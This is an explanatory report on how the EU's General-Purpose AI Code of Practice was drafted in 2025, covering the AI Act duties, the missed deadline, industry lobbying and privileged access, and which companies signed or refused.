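# Pressure on the independent drafters of the EU's general-purpose AI code in 2025

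## The Code and the thirteen experts who drafted it

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is a voluntary guide for AI companies on how they can comply with part of the AI Act, the European Union's 2024 law on artificial intelligence. It covers general-purpose AI models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Gemini, which can perform a wide range of tasks and be built into other firms' products. Thirteen outside experts wrote the Code between autumn 2024 and July 2025. The AI Office, part of the European Commission, appointed them and ran the process, in which around a thousand companies, associations, researchers and officials took part. The experts finished almost ten weeks after the legal deadline. While they worked, companies threatened not to sign, the US government objected, and European executives asked for the law itself to be delayed.

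### What the AI Act requires of providers

A provider is a company that develops a general-purpose AI model and places it on the EU market. Article 53 of the AI Act gives providers four duties. They must keep technical documentation of the model, including how they trained and tested it and what the evaluations found, and give this to the AI Office or national authorities on request. They must give firms that build on the model enough information to understand what it can and cannot do. They must have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, including how they find and respect notices from rightsholders who opt their works out of data mining. They must also publish a summary of the content they used for training, using the AI Office's template. Providers of open-source models are exempt from the first two duties unless the model carries systemic risk.

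Models with systemic risk are, roughly, the most capable ones. A model is presumed to belong to this class once its training has used more than 10^25 floating-point operations, a measure of total computation. Farrell and Emborg (2025), who work on AI policy at Pour Demain and the Future of Life Institute, cite an estimate that eleven companies worldwide have models above that threshold. Under Article 55, these companies must also evaluate their models by state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. They must assess and reduce systemic risks at EU level, report serious incidents to the AI Office "without undue delay", and give the model and its physical infrastructure "an adequate level of cybersecurity protection".

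Neither article defines "undue delay" in days or gives a test for "adequate". The Code was meant to supply such answers, and a good deal of money and effort depended on them. Copyright is the easiest example to follow. In *The European Union's AI code of practice*, a briefing for members of the European Parliament, Marcelin and Apraxine (2025) describe rightsholders who wanted strict technical measures, providers who wanted more freedom, and a law so uncertain that either approach could have gone into the Code. The final text commits signatories to obey robots.txt, a file in which a website's owner lists what automated crawlers should leave alone, and to respect other suitable machine-readable notices. Rightsholders had argued that robots.txt gave them too few options but had not agreed on a replacement, so the drafters had to choose.

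### What a signature does

Under Article 56, the AI Office encourages and facilitates the drafting of codes of practice, which must cover at least the duties in Articles 53 and 55. It may invite providers and national authorities to participate, while civil society, academia, downstream firms and independent experts "may support the process". The code was legally due by 2 May 2025, three months before the duties began to apply.

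Under the same article, the Commission could issue its own common rules if no code was final by 2 August 2025 or if the AI Office judged the code inadequate. It would have done so through an implementing act, which a committee of national experts can block by qualified majority. Unlike the code, which providers could decline to sign, these rules would have been mandatory.

Signing the Code is voluntary, but a company that refuses has the same duties under Articles 53 and 55 as one that signs. Carrying out a threat not to sign would therefore not have exempted a company from the law. Signing gives a company a simpler way to demonstrate compliance, because it may point to the Code until there is a harmonised standard, a technical norm from the official European standards bodies. Farrell and Emborg did not expect one before August 2027. A company that does not sign must show "alternative adequate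 means of compliance", and the Commission decides whether those means are adequate.

The Code carries less legal weight than a harmonised standard, because only the standard gives providers that meet it a presumption that they comply with the law. The drafters wrote in the preamble of their *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) that adherence "does not constitute conclusive evidence of compliance", so the Commission could still find a signatory in breach.

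To make signing attractive, the European Commission promised in its *General FAQ* to focus its enforcement on whether signatories keep to the Code, and to trust them more. Farrell and Emborg expected non-signatories to face more requests for information. A provider may opt out of individual chapters, but it then loses the benefits of signing for the duties those chapters cover. The Commission also promised that, for the first year, the AI Office would treat signatories that had not implemented every commitment immediately after signing as acting in good faith, and would not reproach them for violating the AI Act.

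That year of leniency matched the law's timetable. The duties have applied since 2 August 2025, but under Article 113 the provision on fines took effect only on 2 August 2026. In *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025), the European Commission described the rules as enforceable after one year for new models and after two years for existing ones. Companies have until 2 August 2027 to bring models from before August 2025 into compliance. The maximum fine, under Article 101, is 3% of a provider's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission takes commitments under a code into account when it sets a fine.

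### The drafters

Article 56 does not provide for chairs and mentions independent experts only among those who may support the work. The AI Office itself decided to have them draft the code. In its July 2024 call for participants, the European Commission (2024) announced four working groups whose chairs and vice-chairs would synthesise the submissions. The AI Office chose them from experts who had applied, based on their expertise, available time and independence, which ruled out financial interests. It also considered gender and geographic diversity. The chairs and vice-chairs were unpaid, but a consortium of consultancies, including the French firm Wavestone, supported them.

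| Working group | Drafter | Role | Position at the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Transparency and copyright | Nuria Oliver | Co-chair | Director, ELLIS Alicante Foundation |
| | Alexander Peukert | Co-chair | Law professor, Goethe University Frankfurt |
| | Rishi Bommasani | Vice-chair | Society lead at an AI research centre, Stanford University |
| | Céline Castets-Renard | Vice-chair | Law professor, University of Ottawa |
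| 2. Risk assessment | Matthias Samwald | Chair | Associate professor, Medical University of Vienna |
| | Marta Ziosi | Vice-chair | Postdoctoral researcher, University of Oxford |
| | Alexander Zacherl | Vice-chair | Independent systems designer, formerly at the UK AI Safety Institute and DeepMind |
| 3. Technical risk mitigation | Yoshua Bengio | Chair | Professor, Université de Montréal, and founder of the Mila institute |
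| | Daniel Privitera | Vice-chair | Founder and executive director, KIRA Center |
| | Nitarshan Rajkumar | Vice-chair | Doctoral candidate, University of Cambridge |
| 4. Governance of risk | Marietje Schaake | Chair | Fellow, Stanford University |
| | Markus Anderljung | Vice-chair | Director of policy and research, Centre for the Governance of AI |
| | Anka Reuel | Vice-chair | Doctoral candidate, Stanford University |

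The group can only loosely be called academics. Oliver, Zacherl, Privitera and Anderljung worked outside universities, and the rest ranged from doctoral candidates to Bengio, a winner of the Turing Award, computer science's best-known prize. Eight of the thirteen held posts at institutions outside the EU.

In practice, the first working group did two separate jobs, transparency and copyright, with the two law professors handling copyright. The other three groups produced the rules for models with systemic risk. The final text follows this split, with a Transparency chapter and a Copyright chapter for all providers, and a Safety and Security chapter for the few with the most advanced models. The Code contains twelve commitments, which are general promises, and forty measures, which are the specific steps for carrying them out.

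The AI Office kept some related questions for itself. It wrote the template for the public summary of training data, although Article 56 lists the level of detail in that summary among the matters for a code. It also kept the question of who counts as a provider, for instance when a firm modifies someone else's model. In *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published* (2025), the European Commission promised separate guidance on that point. Companies therefore spent much of the process commenting on rules without knowing for certain which of them the rules would cover.

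### The drafting rounds

The AI Office opened a public consultation alongside its call in July 2024 and received 427 submissions. Drafting started with an online meeting of nearly a thousand participants on 30 September. On 23 October the drafters held their first workshop with providers. Each round included such a workshop, which gave the companies a separate meeting with the drafters that most other participants did not get. The European Commission, on its page *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, justified the workshops on the grounds that providers were the Code's main addressees. Civil society organisations eventually had a workshop of their own.

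The drafters presented their first draft on 14 November 2024. Over the following week they took questions in working-group meetings, polled the participants and received 354 written submissions. According to the European Commission's *Second Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published* (2024), they presented the draft to national experts from the 27 member states on 27 November, went to the AI Board (which represents the member states under the AI Act) on 10 December, and appeared before a European Parliament working group the next day. The second draft came out on 19 December, five weeks after the first, which was a demanding schedule for unpaid people with other jobs.

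Feedback on the second draft ran until 15 January 2025 and brought 336 submissions. The third draft, which the Commission had announced for the week of 17 February, appeared on 11 March, with comments due by 30 March. The Commission then still expected to have a finished Code in May, a month later than first planned. The closing plenary was not held until 3 July, and the final text followed on 10 July, partly because of the volume of comments and the politics around them. On 1 August the AI Office and the AI Board published their adequacy assessment, which found that the Code covers the legal duties. Those duties began to apply the next day.

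### A text without a veto

Participants in these rounds could comment, but no company, association or government had a vote on the wording. Under Article 56, the AI Office and the AI Board were to aim for a code that took "due account of the needs and interests of all interested parties", a much weaker standard than consensus. The drafters could therefore keep a measure that most of the industry disliked, or drop one that every civil society group wanted.

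The drafters could not make providers sign the Code, and a code that no major provider signed would have had little practical use, however well written. In its 2024 call, the Commission described the closing plenary as the occasion for providers to say whether they would use the Code. A company without a veto could therefore still get a measure removed by making the drafters believe that it would otherwise not sign. Only about eleven companies were in the scope of the Safety and Security chapter, so each refusal would have been conspicuous. Rightsholders and civil society groups had no comparable leverage, since the Code did not depend on their signatures. They could appeal to members of the European Parliament, national governments and the public.

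There was a limit on how far the drafters could give way. The AI Office and the AI Board had to find that the text covered Articles 53 and 55, so a Code that satisfied every provider by leaving out a legal duty should have failed. But the limit was soft. With duties as open as "assess and mitigate possible systemic risks", a demanding text and a fairly thin one could both plausibly pass. (In July 2026 the European Union amended this procedure: the Commission now makes the assessment, taking "utmost account" of the AI Board's opinion, and it has lost its earlier power to give a code general validity across the Union.)

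The Commission's power to impose common rules should have strengthened the drafters' hand, because a company that helped make the Code fail risked facing binding rules instead. But this depended on companies believing that the Commission would act. The Commission wrote in its 2024 call that it "will" provide common rules if the Code proved inadequate, although under the AI Act it only "may" do so. By April 2025, as Marcelin and Apraxine note, the Commission had published an action plan for AI that included cutting red tape and simplifying EU rules. A company could reasonably doubt that the same Commission would rush to impose binding rules on AI that summer. The fallback also offered the drafters little comfort, since it would have meant that their own text had failed.

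The Commission's AI Office appointed the drafters, organised their meetings and published their drafts, and it would later help to decide whether the result was adequate. The independence rules kept company money away from the thirteen, and because they were unpaid, the Commission had no salary to withhold. Neither safeguard protected the Commission itself from pressure. It had its own political priorities and had to deal with member states and foreign governments, so anyone who failed to persuade the drafters could still lobby the Commission.

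## How the May 2025 deadline was missed

The AI Act allowed nine months for the Code, from the law's entry into force on 1 August 2024 to 2 May 2025. The opening meeting took place on 30 September, two months into that period. The drafters then had about seven months for three rounds of writing and comment, with no time set aside in case a round overran.

### February to May

The drafting first fell behind schedule in February. When the European Commission released the second draft on 19 December, it promised the third for the week of 17 February. A plenary on 27 January summed up the comments, which left the drafters about three weeks to rewrite the text. They needed longer, and on 21 February the Commission changed the date on its website to the end of the month or early March, according to Agence Europe's *Publication of third version of European AI Code of Practice postponed* (2025).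 The third draft appeared on 11 March, about three weeks late.

The schedule put the legal deadline of 2 May in serious doubt. Written comments closed on 30 March, which left the drafters 33 days to read them, revise the text and finish it. In the previous round they had taken 55 days from the close of comments to publication. At the same pace, the final text would have come out on 24 May.

The European Commission's wording became vaguer as the May deadline approached. On 6 March, Ehle and Storm wrote in *EU's AI Code Of Practice Creates Risk Of Regulatory Clashes* (2025) that the late third draft had reportedly pushed the final version from April to May. Five days later, the Commission said that the Code "should be ready in May". By 29 March, the Commission's timeline had "From May 2025", with no end date.

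The drafters wrote in the opening statement of the *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* that "additional time for consultation and deliberation" would be needed. This is weak evidence that they were announcing a delay, because almost the same sentence appears in the first draft, which the European Commission published in November 2024, more than five months before the deadline. The third draft also still gave 2 May as the date by which the Code should be ready.

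Companies received confirmation of the delay on the day of the deadline. Bertuzzi (2025), in *AI model providers get confirmation of delays to EU code of practice*, reported for the news service MLex that they might have to wait a couple more months. A few days later, the AI Office told participants to expect the Code "ahead of August 2025". On 12 May, the head of the AI Office, Lucilla Sioli, narrowed this to July (Newman, 2025, *AI model providers to see EU code of practice in July*).

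Missing the 2 May deadline had little legal effect in itself, because the Commission's power to impose common rules depended on a later date, 2 August.

### The July workshops

As of 10 June, the Commission expected to have the Code, its guidelines on who the rules covered and the template for training-data summaries ready by the first week of July. Bertuzzi (2025) also reported in *EU executive pushes on with AI models code of practice* that officials were holding bilateral talks with leading AI companies to secure their support. The companies were still "in the dark" about the copyright rules.

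The AI Office invited companies to a workshop on 2 July. Kroet (2025), in *EU Commission to stage workshop in effort to push companies to sign*, described an internal document that listed two topics, the final Code and the "benefits of signing the Code". The closing plenary followed on 3 July. According to CADE's *European Commission faces pressure as deadline nears for AI Code of Practice*, the completed text included previously undisclosed copyright provisions. This must refer to revised wording, since the second and third drafts already had copyright sections.

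Publication followed on 10 July, 69 days after the deadline and 23 days before the duties began to apply.

### Competing explanations

The AI Office explained the delay to participants by saying that it was "prioritising extended feedback cycles (as requested by all stakeholders)" and wanted to give them four weeks to respond to a consultation on the guidelines, according to the message quoted in LexisNexis' *EU AI Act* (2025). In *US companies still engaging with AI Code despite Trump, says EU official* (Kroet, 2025), an AI Office official also said that the Commission had received requests to keep consultations open longer.

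Such requests are plausible. STM, an association of academic publishers, mentions in *Lobbying intensifies on EU Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI* that Spain and other governments wanted a comprehensive revision before adoption. But longer consultation explains only part of the delay. The Commission had announced that comments on the second draft would close on 15 January and that the third draft would follow in February. Comments closed on that date, so they cannot explain why the third draft was late. Comments on the third draft closed almost five weeks before the May deadline, and no fourth public draft followed. If feedback continued after that, it was given in meetings, and the June talks that Bertuzzi described were with companies.

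The guidelines are a better explanation, at least for May. MLex also named aligning them with the Code as a cause, and the two texts did depend on each other. The drafters had written the third draft assuming that only a few companies would have models with systemic risk. If the AI Office interpreted "provider" broadly, much smaller firms could have come under rules meant for a few large ones.

Even so, a four-week consultation that began in April was over by the end of May. The Commission published the guidelines on 18 July, according to Simmons & Simmons' *AI View* (2025), eight days after the Code. Work on the guidelines may have slowed the drafters, but the Code still came out first. It also came out before the training-data template, which the Commission had planned to adopt in the second quarter of 2025. The template was still missing on 16 July, when Verfassungsblog's *The GPAI Code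 of Practice* (2025) appeared.

MLex's other explanation was that the Commission needed time to win the support of major AI companies while the US government was applying pressure. This fits well with June and early July, when the bilateral talks and the workshop on the benefits of signing took place. Bertuzzi, interviewed by Jahangir (2025) in *How the EU's Voluntary AI Code is Testing Industry and Regulators Alike*, added a political motive. The Commission was under pressure to show that the AI Act did not hold back innovation, and company signatures were the best available proof. The AI Office never gave this as a reason, and doing so during a public consultation would have been awkward.

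*EU Rules for General Purpose AI Model Developers Are Ready* (Caroli and Uuk, 2025) also attributes the delay partly to criticism from US technology companies and the Trump administration. But the US government sent its letter to the Commission in April, after the third draft had come out late and the Commission had stopped naming a day in May, so the letter may have prolonged the delay but did not start it. The official who spoke to Kroet in May reported noticing no change in American companies' attitude to the Code since the change of administration, but the official needed those companies to sign and so had good reason to say this.

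CCIA Europe, a lobby group whose members include Alphabet, Meta and Apple, blamed the missed deadline on the content of the drafts. Its senior policy manager, Boniface de Champris, said, "Months [were] lost to debates that went beyond the AI Act's agreed scope" (Haeck, 2025, *EU sails past deadline to tame AI models amid vocal US opposition*). The group had already made this complaint on the day the second draft was published. *EU's GPAI Code* (2024) contains its objections to mandatory third-party assessment and to different treatment for smaller and larger developers, both of which the group said legislators had already rejected.

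Arguments over such proposals must have taken up some of the drafters' time. But after months of these arguments, the process was about three weeks behind schedule on 11 March, so "months lost" exaggerates the delay up to then. CCIA Europe's members were also one side of the debate. In its December statement, CCIA Europe had called the process "rushed", which suggests that the timetable was too short even before anyone had missed a date.

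Just before the deadline, Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, two groups that monitor corporate influence, published a report alleging that large technology companies had pressed the Commission to water down the Code and had "enjoyed structural advantages" in the drafting. The allegation concerned the Code's content, and weakening the text would not necessarily have delayed it. In July, Bram Vranken, a researcher at Corporate Europe Observatory, did call "Delay. Pause. Deregulate." the industry's playbook, but by then companies were openly asking for the law itself to be postponed.

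It is also unclear whether the companies wanted the Code to be late, since a delay gave them more time to argue but left them less time to prepare. *Commission mulls offering companies signing AI Code compliance grace period* (Kroet, 2025) reports that on 27 June Google's representatives asked the cabinet of Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, about grace periods because the Code and guidelines would appear "only days ahead of their applicability".

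In the interview with Jahangir, Bertuzzi offered a more mundane explanation, which may be the best one for the first months. He considered the AI Act's deadlines unrealistic and partly blamed members of the European Parliament, who had pushed for a tight timetable. The Commission was also short of staff and had been looking for almost a year for someone to run its AI safety unit. Even without a lobbying campaign, thirteen unpaid experts with hundreds of submissions to read could easily have fallen three weeks behind by March, and with 33 days left they had no realistic way to catch up.

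At the pace of the previous round, the text would have been ready in late May, so overload does not so easily explain why it took until July. The best-documented reason for the extra six or seven weeks is the effort to win over companies. It is not public how much of that time the drafters spent on the text and how much the Commission spent persuading companies.

### What "the end of 2025" meant

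A new date caused confusion on 3 July, when a Commission spokesperson told Reuters that the AI Board was discussing when to "implement" the Code, possibly at the end of 2025. In an early version of the story, which the Cyprus Mail carried, Reuters took this to mean that the Code itself might not come until then, "marking a six-month delay". Reuters' *Code of practice to help firms comply with AI rules may apply* (2025) gives a different sequence: the Commission would present the Code within days, companies would sign in August, and the guidance would probably "kick in" at the end of the year.

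The later version was right. In the European Commission's *Midday press briefing from 04/07/2025* (2025), a journalist asked the spokesperson Thomas Regnier what he meant by implementation. He replied that the Commission would present the Code, companies could then sign it, and the date from which signatories committed themselves to it "can be discussed". The end of 2025 therefore referred to when signatories would apply the Code, not to when it would be published or signed. It did not concern the AI Act either, for which Regnier said there was "no stop the clock", "no grace period" and "no pause".

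The code was published and signed before the end of the year. The AI Office invited providers to sign on 17 July, according to *European Commission Publishes GPAI Code of Practice Ahead of August 2025* (2025). On 1 August the Commission published a first list of signatories, which included OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft, according to MLex's *AI Act’s code of practice as official compliance tool confirmed* (2025).

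Companies still got much of the extra time they had asked for. The Commission promised to treat signatories as acting in good faith for the first year, which was in effect a grace period lasting well beyond December. Bertuzzi told Jahangir that officials had first proposed such a period in private meetings with providers and acknowledged it only after press reports. Regnier's denial was correct about the deadlines in the law, but it did not fully describe what the Commission was prepared to offer.

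### Who decided, and who paid for it

The AI Office announced the extension and presented it as a matter of its own priorities. It also ran the timetable, conducted the guidelines consultation and called the July workshop, so the formal decision appears to have been the Commission's. But the drafters were writing the Code, and if they had no finished text on 2 May, the AI Office had nothing to publish. No public document shows whether they asked for the extra ten weeks, agreed to them or only learned of them. On 10 July the Commission wrote that it had "received" the final version from the experts, which suggests it had been waiting for them, but the AI Office had arranged to show companies the final Code eight days earlier.

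CSIS's *Talks on the EU AI Act Code of Practice* explains that the spring deadline was meant to give providers time to prepare for August. They should have had three months with the finished Code but got just over three weeks. They had 15 days with the guidelines, and about as long between the invitation to sign and the first list of signatories. Large companies that had followed every draft could probably cope, particularly since no fines were possible for another year. Smaller firms that adapt other companies' models were worse off, because until 18 July they could not be sure whether the rules applied to them.

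The missing template for training data summaries was a separate problem. Bertuzzi pointed out that even a summary could expose a company to lawsuits from rightsholders and investigations by data protection authorities. He wondered how many companies would commit to the Code before seeing what they would have to disclose.

Rightsholders and civil society groups lost influence. The last public draft was four months old when the final text appeared, and the companies had held bilateral talks in the meantime. Nemitz and Oueslati (2025), in *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice*, complained on 30 June that the Commission had given "privileged access" to a small number of leading US companies. The Commission had responded to a similar charge in May that all participants "had the same opportunity to engage in the process through the same ...", but that was before the June talks,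 so the response does not cover them.

The delay also caused problems for the Commission, because its AI Office and the AI Board had only 22 days for the adequacy assessment. The late Code gave companies and governments an argument for postponing the law. The drafters had to keep working for ten more weeks, under what Bertuzzi called "immense political pressure".

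## Companies' threats not to sign, and Meta's refusal

The companies that the Commission was trying to win over in June 2025 had been threatening since February not to sign the code. They could refuse without breaking any rule, though they would still be subject to the AI Act. But a refusal could hurt the Commission politically, because it had come to rely on signatures as proof that the law was workable. Nemitz, a retired Commission director, and Oueslati wrote that some in the EU had made big technology companies' signatures "the currency of the Code's success". A provider could therefore ask for a weaker text or easier treatment in return for signing.

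In Corporate Europe Observatory's *Coded for Privileged Access*, an unnamed civil society representative predicted that without the companies' signatures the Code would be "a joke, a massive waste of resources". The representative expected that the companies would not get everything they wanted, "but enough to get them to sign".

Nemitz and Oueslati argued that the Commission could respond to such threats by giving a stricter text "general validity" across the Union, as the AI Act then allowed, without the companies' signatures. Like the Commission's power to impose common rules, this would deter companies only if they believed the Commission would use it.

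### The attacks of February 2025

Joel Kaplan, Meta's chief global affairs officer, said in a video interview for a Brussels audience in early February that the second draft's requirements were "unworkable and technically unfeasible" and went "beyond the requirements" of the AI Act (Haeck, 2025, *EU rules for advanced AI are step in wrong direction, Google says*). He indicated that Meta would not sign the Code in its current form. Kent Walker, Google's president of global affairs, called the Code a "step in the wrong direction" and objected to its rules on copyright and on model testing by third parties. He said it was "too soon to tell" whether Google would sign.

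Both men left room to change their position, and both spoke just before the AI Action Summit in Paris, where the Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, and Henna Virkkunen wanted to show that Europe was open for business. Virkkunen promised there that the Code would not create "any extra burden". She may have planned to say something similar anyway, since simplification was already Commission policy, but the companies could now cite a public promise against the next draft.

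In private, the companies were more specific. *Summary of the AI Act Code of Practice*, an unsigned industry paper in the German parliament's lobby register, gives a good idea of their objections to the second draft. It opposes mandatory third-party risk assessments, exact parameter counts, reports every six months, and checks on the copyright status of datasets acquired from others. Its objection to the draft's key performance indicators is one of its weaker points, because Article 56 of the AI Act expressly allows a code to contain them. The paper also proposes limiting the copyright duties to respect opt-outs and check datasets to "reasonable efforts", a phrase that appeared in several copyright measures of the third draft a few weeks later.

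### The investigation into the companies' access

Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl published their investigation on 30 April 2025, two days before the legal deadline. They had interviewed insiders, several anonymously, and obtained lobby papers, including confidential ones from Meta, Google and Microsoft. In its paper, Meta called the second draft "regulatory overreach".

The two groups' main evidence on access is a list of organisations reportedly invited to the workshops for providers. Fifteen of them, nearly half, were US companies, including Google, Microsoft, Meta, Apple, Amazon, OpenAI and Anthropic. Some 350 other organisations had no access to these workshops. In the large meetings, they submitted questions beforehand through an online tool and voted on which ones the drafters should answer, but they could not unmute themselves or write comments. Sources said that participants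 never received minutes of the provider workshops, despite a commitment to distribute them. Dinah van der Geest of Article 19, a free-expression organisation, said that participants at the only workshop for civil society, held after the third draft, learned that only minor changes were still possible.

In a private meeting with the Commission in January, Google complained that other stakeholders "heavily outweighed" model developers. This was true by headcount, since the AI Office had admitted nearly four hundred organisations and only a few dozen were providers. But most of those organisations could not question the drafters directly, so headcount is a poor measure of influence.

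In *Big Tech watered down AI Code of Practice* (Kroet, 2025), Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier denied that anyone had received "structural favouring". He said everyone had used the same channels, but that is hard to reconcile with workshops that only providers could attend.

The investigation is much less conclusive about what the access achieved. Its best example concerns "large-scale, illegal discrimination", which the second draft listed among the systemic risks that companies had to assess. Google and Microsoft asked, in identical wording, for this assessment to become optional, and the third draft made it optional. The wording shows that the two companies coordinated, and the sequence suggests that the drafters listened to them, but this does not establish why the drafters made the change or whether they would have made it without the lobbying. The drafters cannot easily explain,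 because they signed confidentiality declarations that prevent them from disclosing details of the process until July 2030 without the AI Office's approval.

The two groups also did not count how often companies met the drafters or the AI Office about the Code. The invitation list shows who could attend the workshops, but not who came or what they said. The same groups counted meetings in a later analysis. According to Digital Watch's *Big Tech ramps up Brussels lobbying as EU considers easing digital rules*, technology companies declared 146 meetings with the Commission and 232 with members of the European Parliament in the first half of 2025, or about three per working day. MLex's *Tech lobby's expenditure in EU hit record high* (2025) adds that Amazon met Commission officials most often and Meta met members of Parliament most often. Artificial intelligence was the most common subject,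 but the totals cover all technology policy, so they do not show how many meetings were about the Code. They also exclude any meetings between companies and the thirteen drafters.

The groups separately complained about the consortium of consultants that supported the drafting. One member, Wavestone, had won a Microsoft partner award in late 2024, while already working for the AI Office. Accenture, which works closely with Amazon, Google and Microsoft, had bought a second member, Intellera. The third, the think tank CEPS, counted Apple, Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft among its paying members. Kroet (2025) reported in *Conflicted consultants influencing EU's AI Code* that the groups took the matter in June 2025 to the European Ombudsman, who examines complaints about EU institutions.

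Insiders said that the consultants prepared meetings, collected questions and summarised written submissions. The summaries mattered because the thirteen unpaid drafters had hundreds of documents to read, but the investigation contains no example of a slanted one. Christoph Demmke, a professor of public management whom the groups consulted, said that such ties were not automatically a conflict of interest. He considered them legal but possibly problematic from a democratic point of view.

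### The legal case for special access

Providers had a stronger case for separate meetings than their critics usually acknowledged. Article 56 of the AI Act lets the AI Office invite providers "to participate" in drawing up a code, while civil society and other experts may only "support the process". The idea of a code seems to go back to a November 2023 paper in which France, Germany and Italy proposed "mandatory self-regulation" for general-purpose AI models. Under that approach, companies would have written the rules largely by themselves, so inviting a thousand outsiders was a departure from it. Jimmy Farrell of Pour Demain told Corporate Europe Observatory that the arrangement "could be seen as a compromise", since the Act did not oblige the AI Office to include civil society.

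There are also practical arguments for drafters speaking with providers at length. Only providers have to carry out the duties in Articles 53 and 55, and only they can sign the code. They also know the most about how their models work, and without their input the drafters would probably have written some measures that nobody could implement. The drafters were free to meet individually with any participant who asked, but a company with a large policy team could make more use of that than an organisation with one person following the whole process.

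But Article 56 also calls for taking "due account" of the interests of all interested parties. The article justifies inviting providers to workshops, though it is a much weaker basis for withholding the minutes from everyone else or for showing the companies a text that other participants had not seen.

Nemitz and Oueslati alleged that the Commission had given a small number of leading US companies "exclusive access to the latest version of the text". They did not say when this happened or how they knew. There is better evidence for a more limited head start. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *AI model providers invited to key meeting on EU code of practice* that providers were to see the final version at the workshop on 2 July, a day before the closing plenary. If they first saw the text then, they had little chance to change it, but access in June, while the drafters were still working on it,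 would have given them an opportunity that nearly all other participants lacked.

### The lenient first year

The Commission's clearest concession to the companies was a promise to presume for a year that signatories were acting in good faith. The promise did not change the Code's text, and it was less generous than it looks.

The Commission's enforcement powers over these models did not begin until 2 August 2026, so it could not fine any company before then, signatory or not. Signatories gained protection from a later case based on their conduct in the meantime. Bertuzzi told Jahangir that the Commission could send requests for information from September 2025 and open a full investigation once it had the power, though whether it would follow through was "still to be seen". He said signatories would be on the "good guys list", while a company that refused would be "putting a target" on its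 back.

Companies had complained that they would see the final rules only days before the rules applied. This was probably one of the less harmful forms of pressure on the drafters, because the Commission could respond by giving companies more time. Without that time, companies would have had another reason to demand shorter and vaguer commitments.

The AI Office invited providers to sign on 17 July, and Meta refused the next day.

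### Meta's statement of 18 July

Kaplan announced the decision on LinkedIn. "Europe is heading down the wrong path on AI," he wrote, according to Bloomberg Law's *Meta Says It Won't Sign EU's AI Code, Calling It Overreach* (2025). He said Meta would not sign because the Code introduced "legal uncertainties for model developers" and contained "measures which go far beyond the scope of the AI Act", but he did not name any of those measures. Kroet noted in *Meta rebuffs EU's AI Code of Practice* that he also endorsed the European executives' letter asking for a delay.

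Nemitz and Oueslati had already pointed to Meta's February announcement, made months before the text was finished, as proof that signatures had little to do with the Code's content. This slightly overstates the case, because Kaplan rejected the draft "in its current form", which made his threat conditional. The drafters then revised the text twice, in several places in the companies' favour, but in July he made much the same complaint.

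Meta may never have seriously meant to sign. It may instead have objected to something that survived both revisions and been unwilling to accept any version the drafters would have accepted. The February statement fits both explanations. It shows that Meta was hostile before any last-minute changes to the final text, but not that its objections were insincere, so they still deserve an answer.

#### Legal uncertainty

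Much was still uncertain on the day Kaplan wrote. The Commission published its guidelines on who counts as a provider that same day, and the template for training-data summaries had still been missing two days earlier. The AI Office and the AI Board had not yet assessed the Code. Until the guidelines appeared, it was also unclear whether that assessment or a formal act of the Commission, the two procedures in Article 56, would give the Code legal effect.

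Most of this had little to do with what the drafters had written. Refusing to sign did not help, because the guidelines and the template apply to all providers, whether or not they signed. The Code's legal status became clear with the adequacy assessment on 1 August, two weeks after Meta refused, and Meta could have waited for it.

Signatories still face some uncertainty, because the Commission can find them in breach of the law. Some of the Code's wording is also open to argument, unavoidably, since it covers models that do not exist yet. But companies that do not sign are no better off, because they have no agreed text to cite.

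Nemitz and Oueslati thought that refusing to sign could also hurt a company in American courts, where a judge might treat ignoring the Code as a failure of reasonable care. This is a prediction, as they cited no such ruling. Meta's lawyers may instead have feared that signing would give opponents a list of promises to quote against the company. Even so, the claim that the Code introduced legal uncertainty is weak, because for most questions it replaced an open phrase in the law with a more definite one.

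#### Measures beyond the AI Act

Meta's second claim is stronger, though it depends on what "beyond the scope" means. If it means that the Code is more detailed than the law, the claim is true but a weak objection, because the Code's purpose was to provide detail. For example, the AI Act requires companies to report serious incidents "without undue delay", and the final Code sets deadlines of two to fifteen days for a first report, depending on the harm. The Act does not contain these deadlines, but it is useful for companies to know when a report is due.

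Independent testing is a better example for Meta. Article 55 requires evaluations but does not say that outsiders must carry them out, and the AI Act's recitals mention internal testing and independent external testing as alternatives. Under the final text, signatories must generally also bring in independent evaluators, with exceptions, for instance, when a company cannot find a qualified evaluator or when the model is similar to one already shown to be safe. This goes beyond the wording of the law, and the industry had opposed it since the second draft. The drafters could reply that a company's tests of its own product are not always "state of the art", but Meta was entitled to interpret the law differently.

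In the Copyright chapter, signatories agree to give rightsholders a contact point for complaints. Article 53 requires only a policy to comply with EU copyright law and does not mention complaints. Signatories also promise safeguards to keep models from reproducing protected works in their output. The law's only specific example is respect for opt-outs, which concerns training, but a policy for complying with copyright law as a whole can reasonably cover output too.

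A few measures therefore go further than the text of the AI Act, but "far beyond" is an exaggeration. The adequacy assessment did not resolve whether the Code exceeds the Act, because the AI Office and the AI Board only had to decide whether it covered the legal duties. A court is unlikely to resolve the question soon either, since a company that objects to a voluntary measure can decline to sign, and one that has signed is unlikely to sue over a commitment it chose to make.

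Meta's grounds for complaint were limited, because a voluntary code may ask for more than the law does, and a company that doesn't sign has to do only what the law requires. Meta's difficulty was that the Commission was likely to judge every company against the Code. A non-signatory without independent testing may one day have to explain why its own approach is just as good.

### The companies that signed

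Mistral, the French AI company, was among the first to say it would sign, although it had also signed the executives' letter asking for a delay. Before Meta announced its refusal, OpenAI had also said it would sign. The Commission's first list of signatories, published on 1 August 2025, also included Anthropic, Microsoft, Amazon and IBM. *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code* (Kroet, 2025) puts the number of signatories that day at 26. TechInformed noted that none of them was Chinese.

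Google waited until 30 July to say it would sign. In Google's *We will sign the EU AI Code of Practice*, Walker still warned of "departures from EU copyright law", steps that would slow approvals, and requirements that could expose trade secrets. Meta had similar objections but refused to sign. Walker also acknowledged that the final version came "closer to supporting Europe's innovation and economic goals than where it began". He had called the Code a step in the wrong direction in February and kept Google's decision open for almost six months, during which the text moved towards what he wanted. Google's lobbying may not have caused every change, but its approach was an excellent example of how a company can use its signature to bargain.

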